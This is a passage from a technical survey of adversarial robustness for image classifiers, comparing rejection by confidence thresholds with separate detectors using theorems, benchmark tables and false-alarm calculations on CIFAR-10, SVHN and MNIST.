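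A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 with rejection would imply 90% at 4/255 without rejection, which is 11 points above the best classifier of 2021. Either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack they tested it with was too weak.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied slow classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector was robust on 75% of images at an L2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, this would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

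Few papers reported the measure that the theorem uses, so Tramèr had to bound it from separate error rates. A detector can fail on a picture by mislabelling the clean version, rejecting the clean version, or accepting an altered version with a wrong label. The share of pictures with at least one of these failures can't exceed the sum of the three shares:

risk ≤ clean error + false rejection rate + missed attack rate

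This is called a union bound. It overestimates the risk when the failures overlap, such as when the detector rejects a clean picture that it would have mislabelled anyway, so the true claims may be even stronger than the ones Tramèr calculated.

Raghuram and colleagues presented one of these detectors in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020). On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 5%. The detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false rejection rate of at most 20%. The risk is then at most 5% + 20% + 19% = 44%, which amounts to a claim that the system is robust on at least 56% of pictures. The best classifier Tramèr knew of classified 10% of pictures correctly under attacks with half that budget.

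Their MNIST result is even less plausible. It allowed an L2 budget of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 5, which no detector can reject without also rejecting real fives. The adaptive attacks used to test the detector must therefore have been far from the strongest possible.

Known classifiers could match only the claims by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table shows both, along with six of the other results.

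| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier in 2021 at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
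| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr chose the papers partly because their results were easy to convert, and left out those that reported only an area under the ROC curve, so 12 out of 14 is not a failure rate for the whole field. Passing the test also doesn't show that a claim is right. Roth and colleagues' detector, which measures how noise changes the logits, passed even though an attack published in 2020 had already reduced its accuracy to zero.

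Classifiers have improved since 2021, but at least two of the verdicts on CIFAR-10 still hold. Lee and colleagues' claim implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies one with 80% at 13/255. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so either implied classifier would have to score at least 80% at 8/255, where RobustBench's leading entry has 73.71%. That entry also trained on extra synthetic images, which favours the detectors in this comparison. The same ranking can't be used to judge the claims by Miller and colleagues and by Raghuram and colleagues, because they use L2 budgets.

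### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison because weak attacks can't inflate them. A classifier from 2020 was certified robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255. By the second theorem, it can be turned into a slow detector that is robust on 39% at 8/255. The network that Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained with an abstain class runs quickly and is certified on 37% at 8/255. When these budgets are doubled, the classifier is certified on 33% at 8/255 and the detector on 32% at 16/255.

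Tramèr takes this close match as evidence that, with current techniques, rejection roughly doubles the budget a system can withstand. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. The first theorem yields a slow classifier, and a slow certified classifier would be unsurprising because anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust network by checking every picture within the budget.

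Later networks with several abstain classes were certified on up to 42.45% of images at 8/255, but this certification doesn't guarantee that they label the clean image correctly. At 16/255, clean accuracy limits the network's success by Tramèr's measure to 33.75%, which is again close to the classifier's 33%.

### Detectors built from robust classifiers

The second construction becomes practical with a faster substitute for its exhaustive search. One option is to use a certified classifier and reject every picture that its certificate doesn't cover. The system may also reject robust pictures that are too hard to certify.

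Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. If a network's outputs change by at most L per unit of L2 distance, a successful attack δ has to satisfy

margin of the original + margin of the altered picture ≤ √2 × L × ‖δ‖

The halfway argument can also be expressed in logits. To turn a "cat" into a "dog", the attacker must use part of the budget to erase the lead of "cat" and can use only the rest to build a lead for "dog". Suppose √2 × L is 2 and the budget is 0.5. The cat margin before the attack and the dog margin after it then add up to at most 1, so a cat with a margin of 0.7 can become a dog with a margin of at most 0.3. A system that rejects every margin up to 1 therefore catches every attack that changes the label.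 If it only has to protect clean pictures that it accepts, rejecting margins up to 0.5 is enough, because two margins above 0.5 would add up to more than 1.

For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value by attacking each picture as it arrives. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean pictures, which is little better than rejecting everything. With an adversarially trained network, the rate fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

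They also report that 62% to 82% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were both rejected and formally certified. The certificate's condition depends on the original picture, so a tester can check it afterwards, but an operator who sees only the altered picture cannot. Full certification requires a valid L for all inputs, and the detectors have one only on specially designed networks.

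In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a PGD attack. Their system rejects a picture if PGD can change its label within a quarter of the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained network was right on 44.8% of pictures without rejection and succeeded on 63.4% with it. But another test in the same paper, with the same kind of attack, gives only 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, rejection added about one point.

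Their full method, which also retrains the network on the unlabelled test pictures, reached 73.9%. Palumbo and colleagues take some reassurance from this being below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79%, but that figure is the accuracy of the best classifier of 2021 at 4/255, and a better classifier would raise it.

### Limits of the two theorems

The slow classifier has to search every picture within ε/2 of its input, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable defence. It also doesn't rule out that slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, in which case a strong detector would not imply anything surprising.

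Tramèr doubts this, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training pictures, yet it does far worse on new ones. For an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes, robustness provably requires more data, however much computation is available. The slow classifier uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further training data. It uses extra computation only when it labels a picture, which is a weaker resource than unlimited computation during training.

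For the same reason, limits that depend on data or accuracy carry over from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier with a certain clean accuracy can be robust at some budget, no detector with that clean accuracy can be robust at twice the budget. Limits that depend on computation don't necessarily carry over, because the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for some artificial problems where finding a robust classifier would take an impractical amount of computation.

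The first proof relies on the triangle inequality, which fails for adversarial patches. A patch attack can change the pixels in one small connected area by any amount. Suppose the attacker changes a small patch in the top left corner and the slow classifier's search changes another small patch in the bottom right. The smallest single patch that covers both is nearly the whole picture, so the detector's guarantee for patches of up to twice the size doesn't cover this combination.

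Both theorems also leave out the drawbacks of rejecting altered pictures, so a detector and a classifier with the same score may not be equally useful to an operator.

### What a larger rejection region costs

Tramèr's theorems compare two kinds of system, whereas *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) studies a single system that its operator can make more or less cautious. The system has two classes, a fixed boundary between them and a region in which it rejects inputs. The nominal error counts clean inputs that the system mislabels or rejects, and the adversarial error counts altered inputs that it accepts and mislabels.

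Enlarging the rejection region provably raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, wherever the region lies, provided that the added part contains both clean inputs that the classifier labelled correctly and altered inputs that it labelled wrongly. The nominal error rises because those clean inputs now count as errors, while clean inputs with the wrong label already did. The adversarial error falls because those altered inputs no longer count as errors.

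In the numerical example, each input is a positive number and the two classes are equally common. The clean inputs follow exponential distributions with rates of 1.5 and 0.5, and the attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. The best boundary for clean inputs is at 1.10, which gives a nominal error of 30.8% and an adversarial error of 40.2%. Rejecting every input within 0.3 of the boundary raises the nominal error to 40.2% and lowers the adversarial error to 30.7%, so each point taken off the adversarial error adds about one point to the nominal error.

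Al Makdah and colleagues also trained four MNIST classifiers, raised the confidence threshold of each from 50% to 100%, and found the same trade-off with ten classes.

The theorem follows almost directly from adding up the errors, and it doesn't rule out other improvements. Better training could reduce both errors by moving the boundary that the theorem holds fixed. The theorem also assumes that the altered inputs follow a fixed distribution, so the attacker doesn't respond to the new rejection region. A real attacker might find an error elsewhere that the system still accepts, and the operator would then reject more inputs for no benefit.

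### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Rejection makes more difference when there is no limit on how much the attacker can change an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker replace any of the test inputs with anything. A classifier that must label every input can't have a useful guarantee in this setting, because an attacker who finds one error can submit it 10,000 times. A detector with a fixed rule has the same weakness if it accepts that input. The paper therefore lets the system see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject.

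The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the available classifiers and that h makes no errors on the training examples. The true rule therefore agrees with h on those examples. If h mislabelled many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new examples from the same source.

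With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of accepted errors and the share of clean inputs rejected are each, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For classifiers that label an interval of numbers positive and everything else negative, d is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With δ = 1%, the limit is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve much on the square root.

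The formula gives no useful guarantee for a modern image classifier. A network's VC dimension, d, grows with its number of parameters, which often run to millions, and the limit exceeds 100% once d is as large as n. When Palumbo and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it succeeded on just 14.5% of pictures, and it reached that rate only at a setting where it rejected nothing.

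Palumbo and colleagues also proved guarantees for limited perturbations. Suppose some available classifier is perfectly robust at 6/255. A system that uses the unlabelled test inputs then has a guarantee at 3/255 if it can't reject inputs, and at 9/255 if it can. The second guarantee holds only if the algorithm finds a suitable classifier, and it may not find one.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a system that must decide on each input as it arrives. Most inputs come from one fixed source, and an attacker inserts the rest. The system labels each input or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Wrong labels always count as errors, but abstentions count only on inputs from the fixed source.

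If the distribution of genuine inputs is known, an earlier algorithm makes at most on the order of d² × log T errors over T rounds. Edelman and Goel prove that if the distribution is unknown, any system may make about √T errors, even when d is 1. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, they give an algorithm whose errors grow roughly as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, √T is 1,000 errors (0.1% of inputs) and T^(2/3) is 10,000 (1%).

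Earlier work showed that no method without abstention can reliably learn such straight-line classifiers when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training data. In the streaming version, abstention makes a guarantee possible because the attacker may need to insert many inputs to cause one error. The guarantee also requires that the system receive the correct label after every decision, which an operator could provide only by having someone check every input.

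## Experiments that compare the two designs directly

Tramèr's theorems cover every way of rejecting inputs, so they give no basis for choosing between the two designs. That choice requires experiments that attack a confidence threshold and a separate detector under the same rules. The few such experiments disagree. Confidence reduction won clearly in 2020, but a separate detector won just as clearly in 2026. Each time, the winner was the only method whose rejection rule was trained against attacks aimed at it.

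### CCAT and two detectors in 2020

Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with two detectors that use the classifier's features: the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector of Ma and colleagues. CCAT used a network with 4.3 million weights and had an error rate of 10.1% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The detectors used a published network with 21.2 million weights and an error rate of 6.4% on the same task.

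Each threshold rejected at most 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures. The table gives the robust error on 1,000 test pictures, taking the worst result for each picture across all attacks. CCAT and the adversarially trained network were trained only on L-infinity changes of up to 0.03.

| Dataset and budget | CCAT | Mahalanobis | LID | Adversarial training with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
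| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | 39.1% | 73.0% | 91.0% | 56.0% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 53.1% | 79.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| SVHN, L2 of 2 | 29.0% | 78.1% | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, L0 of 10 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 68.4% | 94.1% | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 92.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 2 | 52.2% | 90.6% | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 of 10 | 23.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 74.4% |

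CCAT had a lower error than both detectors in every row. An ordinary network with a confidence threshold had an error of 100.0% on CIFAR-10 at the trained budget, so the LID detector was only one percentage point better than no defence.

In two tests, one of the detectors matched CCAT or came close. In the first, the attack started from random noise and looked for a nearby image that the classifier would label confidently. CCAT accepted none of these images on SVHN or CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector accepted none on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, whereas the adversarially trained network accepted at least 75% on both. In the second test, the attacker could freely change a three-pixel border around each CIFAR-10 picture, and CCAT and the LID detector tied at 66.1%.

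Stutz and colleagues attribute the detectors' poor results to their training. CCAT trains against an attack that looks for confident errors, while the detectors were trained only on attacks against the classifier. The last column of the table supports this explanation at the trained budget of 0.03, where the adversarially trained network beat both detectors on both datasets with a simple confidence threshold, even though it was never trained to lower its confidence. But it did much worse than the Mahalanobis detector against L2 attacks on SVHN, so training against an attack isn't enough when the attacker switches to another norm. CCAT's low-confidence target seems to help against such attacks.

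The comparison, if anything, favoured the detectors. It used seven kinds of attack on CCAT but only two on the detectors, both of which follow the gradient of the classifier's probabilities. Neither attack's objective includes the detector's score, so an attack that also lowered that score would probably find more errors.

### L2 errors that are too low

Some of the L2 results in the table can't be right as estimates of the worst case. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes each of them by at most 0.03, the L2 length of the whole change is at most

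0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66

The L2 budget was 2, so the L2 attacker could make every change the L-infinity attacker could, and more. The L2 error should therefore be at least about as high as the L-infinity error. It can be slightly lower because the formula divides by the number of pictures with at least one accepted version, which may grow with the budget. But CCAT's reported error drops from 39.1% under L-infinity to 29.0% under L2 on SVHN, and from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10.

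The L2 attacks must have missed errors that the L-infinity attacks had already found. Allowing for the change in the denominator, CCAT's true L2 error is at least about 38% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR-10. By the same argument, the LID detector's error on CIFAR-10 is at least about 96% rather than 70.6%, and the Mahalanobis detector's is at least about 92% rather than 90.6%.

CCAT still beats both detectors on these corrected figures, but its advantage over TRADES, the variant of adversarial training, is much less certain. TRADES had an L2 error of 70.9% on CIFAR-10, which is 19 points higher than CCAT's reported error but only about 6 points higher than the corrected one.

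### Where CCAT loses to adversarial training

At the trained budget on CIFAR-10, CCAT had an error of 68.4%, higher than every adversarially trained network in the comparison. A network of the same architecture, also trained on half clean and half altered pictures, had an error of 62.7%, and training on altered pictures alone lowered this to 59.9%. TRADES had an error of 43.5%, but the comparison is uneven because its network had 46.1 million weights, more than ten times as many as CCAT's. At twice the trained budget, TRADES also had a lower error than CCAT, at 81.0% against 92.4%.

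CCAT was more accurate on ordinary pictures than an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. It mislabelled 6.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures it accepted, compared with 15.5% for the other network. On pictures with noise, blur and other common defects, the figures were 8.5% and 16.2%. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer CCAT for this reason alone.

### A retest with the same base network

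Chen and colleagues tested CCAT again in 2023 alongside their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR is a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's second theorem and uses an adversarially trained classifier. Like Palumbo and colleagues' system, it rejects an input if a short PGD attack can change the predicted label. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the attack takes ten steps and may change each pixel value by up to 0.0055, or 1.4 levels on the 0–255 colour scale.

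Chen and colleagues proved a bound on CPR's failure rate for two classes, assuming a perfect search. Suppose the search radius is a fraction δ of the attacker's budget ε, with δ no more than one half. CPR's failure rate at budget ε is then no higher than the base classifier's error, without rejection, at budget (1 − δ)ε. Setting δ = 1/2 gives Tramèr's halving of the budget. The CIFAR-10 radius corresponds to δ = 0.175, so CPR at 8/255 would do at least as well as its base classifier at 6.6/255. The bound holds even if rejecting a picture counts as a failure whenever the change is at most (1 − 2δ)ε, here 5.2/255. A larger radius would protect against larger attacks, but CPR would also reject more pictures that had been only slightly altered.

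The experiment compared several rejection rules at 8/255. Each rule rejected about 5% of the correctly labelled clean pictures used to set it, except the abstain class, which rejected fewer. Success is defined by Tramèr's measure.

| Method | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: clean rejected | SVHN: success | SVHN: clean rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 47.6% | 0% | 45.1% | 0% |
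| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 13.0% | 46.1% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 56.7% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 9.0% |
| Abstain class | 46.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 9.1% | 45.3% | 7.7% |

The first three rows use the same classifier training, so they come closest to a controlled comparison of rejection rules. A confidence threshold adds 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN. CPR's separate test adds 9.1 and 10.7 points, and rejects fewer clean pictures. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success on 1,000 pictures, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, but CPR's gains are too large to be chance.

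CPR's results call for some caution because it is hard to attack. The attacker needs a picture that keeps its wrong label after the ten PGD steps, but those steps have no usable gradient. The adaptive attack therefore runs the steps exactly when it computes the output, then calculates the gradient as if they had left the picture unchanged. Against AutoAttack alone, CPR's success rate was 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on SVHN. The strongest adaptive attack lowered these figures to 57.4% and 56.7%, and all the attacks together gave the figures in the table. A better approximation of the gradient might lower them further. The claim does pass Tramèr's test easily, since it implies an ordinary classifier that is right on 56.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 4/255, well below the roughly 79% that the best classifier of 2021 reached.

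CCAT did much worse than in 2020. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on fewer pictures than an adversarially trained network that rejects nothing. On SVHN, its error had been 17 points lower than that of adversarial training with a threshold, but the two were now level. The attack ran a separate search for each wrong class, and Chen and colleagues found it stronger than the one in the original CCAT paper. The baseline also differed in that it trained on altered pictures alone. In that setting, adversarial training had already come within 9 points of CCAT in 2020.

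CCAT kept its advantage in one case, on MNIST with a budget of 0.4 after training at 0.3. It succeeded on 75.5% of digits, while adversarial training with a threshold, rectified confidence and the abstain class all scored zero. CPR reached 90.4%, however, so protection beyond the training budget doesn't require training for low confidence. No method did well on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where CCAT scored 8.8%, the confidence threshold 10.5% and CPR 17.1%.

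The abstain class did poorly partly because Chen and colleagues trained it with PGD instead of the interval bounds that Sheikholeslami and colleagues used. The resulting network rejected no clean SVHN images, and its performance is weak evidence about how well the original, certified version works.

### Groups of networks that disagree

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (Fentham, Parker and Ryan, 2023) compares CCAT with two systems that reject a picture when several networks disagree. In the first, every network votes for a class, and the system rejects the picture if too few agree. In the second, each network only predicts whether the picture belongs to a certain set of about half the classes. With 16 networks, for example, the predictions form a string of 16 ones and zeros. Each class has its own string, and the designer can choose strings that differ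 from each other in at least eight places. The system can then correct up to three wrong predictions, and it rejects any string that differs from every class's string in more than three places.

Correcting errors makes the system less strict. With ten classes, a random string matches a class exactly 0.015% of the time, but it differs from one in at most three places 10.6% of the time. Fentham and colleagues attacked all the systems with PGD and found that error correction could greatly reduce the number of rejected inputs. They recommend it over methods like CCAT only where a few wrong labels are acceptable.

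### A verifier against confidence scores in 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their verifier, the adversarially trained second network, with four scores computed from the ordinary classifier: its confidence, an energy score based on all the logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on its activations. The simplified distance ignores how features vary together, so it would miss the unusual combination of features that revealed the altered cat in the earlier example.

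Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested each score with a PGD attack designed to fool the classifier and lower that score, within a budget of 8/255. Each attack targeted one assigned wrong label. They collected 1,000 images that the classifier gave the assigned label, 100 for each label, and measured the share that the detector accepted. They repeated this with three random seeds on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset.

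| Score | CIFAR-10: attacks accepted | SVHN: attacks accepted | STL-10: attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Classifier's confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

At a false rejection rate of about 5%, the verifier is far better than the other four but still accepts more than half of the attacks on every dataset. If the operator could reject only 1% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the verifier would miss 78.5% of the attacks. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep the one that worked, so the share of vulnerable pictures is probably higher.

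On CIFAR-10, the verifier had an ROC area of 79.1%, while the four other scores had areas of 3.0% or less. On those four scores, the attacks made nearly all the altered pictures look less suspicious than clean photographs.

Two more L-infinity attacks that the verifier had not trained against gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10, with 57.5% and 57.1% accepted. Both use the same budget and follow gradients, so this is only modest evidence that the verifier generalises. A Carlini and Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3 did much better on CIFAR-10, where the verifier accepted 95.6% of the attacks. It accepted 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10.

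The size of the budget may explain much of that pattern. On a 32 by 32 picture, changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3 allows every change the verifier trained on and larger ones too. On the 96 by 96 photographs in STL-10, the L-infinity budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to 5.2. The L2 attacker was therefore stronger than the L-infinity attacker on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not necessarily on STL-10. The experiment can't separate the effect of a new norm from that of a larger change.

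### What the verifier's parts contribute

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one CIFAR-10 run, the full verifier accepted 53.8% of PGD attacks. Without training on attacks, it accepted 99.8%, and its ROC area fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so if it trains only on clean pictures, its support for a label is probably much the same as the classifier's confidence, and the verifier fails about as often.

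The activation signatures improve clean accuracy but weaken detection. Without them, the share of accepted attacks fell from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% on SVHN. Removing the term that keeps the verifier close to the classifier on clean pictures had little effect on the area under the ROC curve but reduced clean accuracy.

### More accuracy, worse ranking

Adversarial training can also make confidence a worse guide to errors. Sournac and colleagues compared six existing methods of adversarial training with EV-AT, their evidential method, using the same networks, training budget and attacks for each. They tested whether a network that is harder to fool also has more useful confidence scores, but they did not include separate detectors.

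Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Generalised risk is the share of all pictures that the system both accepts and mislabels, and the area averages it over every level of coverage. It depends on how many errors the classifier makes and on how well uncertainty ranks them:

area = e² / 2 + e × (1 − e) × (1 − A)

Here e is the error rate, and A is the area under the ROC curve for telling wrong labels from right ones. A is 1 when the ranking is perfect, which leaves only the first term, and 1/2 when the ranking is random, in which case the formula gives an area of e/2.

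The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, for networks trained with basic data augmentation. The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula. IKL-AT is a recent method that aligns the network's outputs for clean and altered pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Generalised risk area | Implied ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 97.5% |
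| Standard, with weight perturbation | 53.6% | 11.6% | 96.5% |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.9% | 11.3% | 93.9% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93.2% |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97.0% |

IKL-AT classifies 4.6 percentage points more attacked pictures correctly than standard adversarial training does, but it ranks its remaining errors less well. Averaged over clean and attacked pictures and four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90%, but the risk area worsened slightly, from 7.85% to 8.00%. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy under attack could therefore give a less useful reject option.

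Sournac and colleagues describe IKL-AT and TRADES with weight perturbation as weak on the risk area under attack in this setting, but in their own figures these two have the lowest, and therefore best, areas of the six existing methods. The weakness appears only when the ranking of errors is separated from accuracy. EV-AT has the lowest area of all, but by the same calculation it ranks errors about as well as standard adversarial training, so its gain over the standard method in this setting comes from making fewer errors.

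Because the attack in this benchmark did not try to get past the rejection rule, errors were easier to recognise under attack than on clean pictures. For standard adversarial training, the implied ROC area is 97.5% under attack and 86.7% on clean pictures. Even under this mild test, limiting errors meant rejecting most attacked pictures in another setting, which used heavier augmentation. If no more than 5% of the accepted labels were to be wrong, TRADES with weight perturbation could accept only 26% of attacked pictures, and IKL-AT could accept 23%.

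### The design or the training

The CIFAR-10 results of 2020 and 2026 fit together if we sort the rejection signals by whether they trained against attacks on themselves.

| Rejection signal | Trained against attacks on itself | Stutz and colleagues: robust error | Vashagh and Razavi-Far: attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | No | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 94.1% | 100.0% |
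| Confidence of a CCAT network | Yes | 68.4% | Not tested |
| Separate verifier | Yes | Not tested | 57.2% |

Training on attacks takes both designs from almost complete failure to stopping a substantial minority of attacks. The verifier's ablation is the best evidence that the training causes this improvement, because it changed only the training and kept the two networks and the rejection rule the same.

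None of these experiments includes both trained methods, CCAT and the verifier, and the 68.4% and 57.2% figures are not comparable. The first is a share of pictures and allows any wrong label, while the second is a share of successful attacks, each aimed at one label. The false rejection limits also differed, at 1% for CCAT and about 5% for the verifier.

The choice of rejection rule affects the results even when the training is the same. With an adversarially trained classifier, Chen and colleagues scored 6.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 using CPR than using a confidence threshold. This favours a separate test, although the classifier had not learned to lower its confidence, and CPR runs ten extra attack steps on every input.

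A direct test would give CCAT and the verifier the same architecture, the same amount of adversarial training and the same limit on false rejections, then attack each defence with every wrong label as a target. In a simpler experiment that needs no new training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far could discard the original classifier and put a confidence threshold on the verifier alone. Clean accuracy would fall by nearly 8 points, and an attacker would have to fool one network instead of two. If the share of attacks accepted hardly changed, that would show that the original classifier protects clean accuracy but adds little security.

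## False rejections and attacks that force rejection

The comparisons above fixed the share of clean pictures that each system could reject, usually at 1% or 5%, and then counted missed attacks. A deployed system may receive so few attacks that nearly everything it rejects comes from legitimate users.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them adversarial. It rejects 1% of the legitimate inputs and catches 60% of the attacks. That gives 9,999 false alarms and 60 true ones, so about 0.6% of the alarms are real. The general formula is

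share of rejections that are attacks = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the share of attacks caught and f the false rejection rate. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1.0%. Cutting false rejections to 0.1%, while still catching 60% of attacks, would raise it to 5.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false rejection rate would have to fall to 0.006%. The 1,000 held-out pictures that Stutz and colleagues used for CCAT are too few to set such a threshold, since it would reject only about six in 100,000 clean pictures.

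How much the false alarms matter depends on what the operator does after a rejection. If a reviewer labels each rejected picture, the reviewer doesn't have to work out whether it is an attack, because a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph and can label it correctly. At 30 seconds per picture, the 10,059 daily reviews take 84 hours, or the work of about ten full-time employees. If the operator instead blocks the sender of every rejected input, it blocks about 167 legitimate senders for each attacker.

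### Which legitimate inputs each design rejects

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, which refuses inputs close to the boundary between classes, from *novelty rejection*, which refuses inputs unlike the training data. A confidence threshold mainly rejects ambiguous inputs, while a detector that measures distance from the training pictures, like that of Lee and colleagues, mainly rejects novel ones.

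The earlier example with two features shows the difference. Cats have average features (2, 2) and dogs (6, 6), and the detector rejects squared distances above 5.99. Take two unaltered photographs of dogs:

| | Dog that resembles a cat | Dog in an unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (4.1, 4.1) | (7, 5) |
| Softmax probability of "dog" | 61% | 99.99% |
| Squared distance from the dog average | 4.0 | 10.0 |
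| Confidence threshold of 90% | Reject | Accept |
| Distance detector | Accept | Reject |

If the probabilities are accurate, 39% of pictures like the first are really cats, so rejecting them prevents many errors. Rejecting pictures like the second prevents almost none, because the classifier labels them correctly.

The results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough check on real pictures. They give the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier without rejection, and its accuracy on accepted pictures under two rejection rules. If the same network produced all of these figures, subtraction shows what each rule rejected:

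| Dataset and rule | Clean pictures rejected | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CPR | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| SVHN, confidence threshold | 8.9% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| SVHN, CPR | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had mislabelled more than half of the pictures rejected by either the confidence threshold or CPR. If rejections were unrelated to the classifier's errors, only 15% of the rejected pictures would have been mislabelled. CPR is a separate test, but it does as well as the confidence threshold here because it also detects pictures near a class boundary. What the score measures therefore matters more than whether a separate component computes it.

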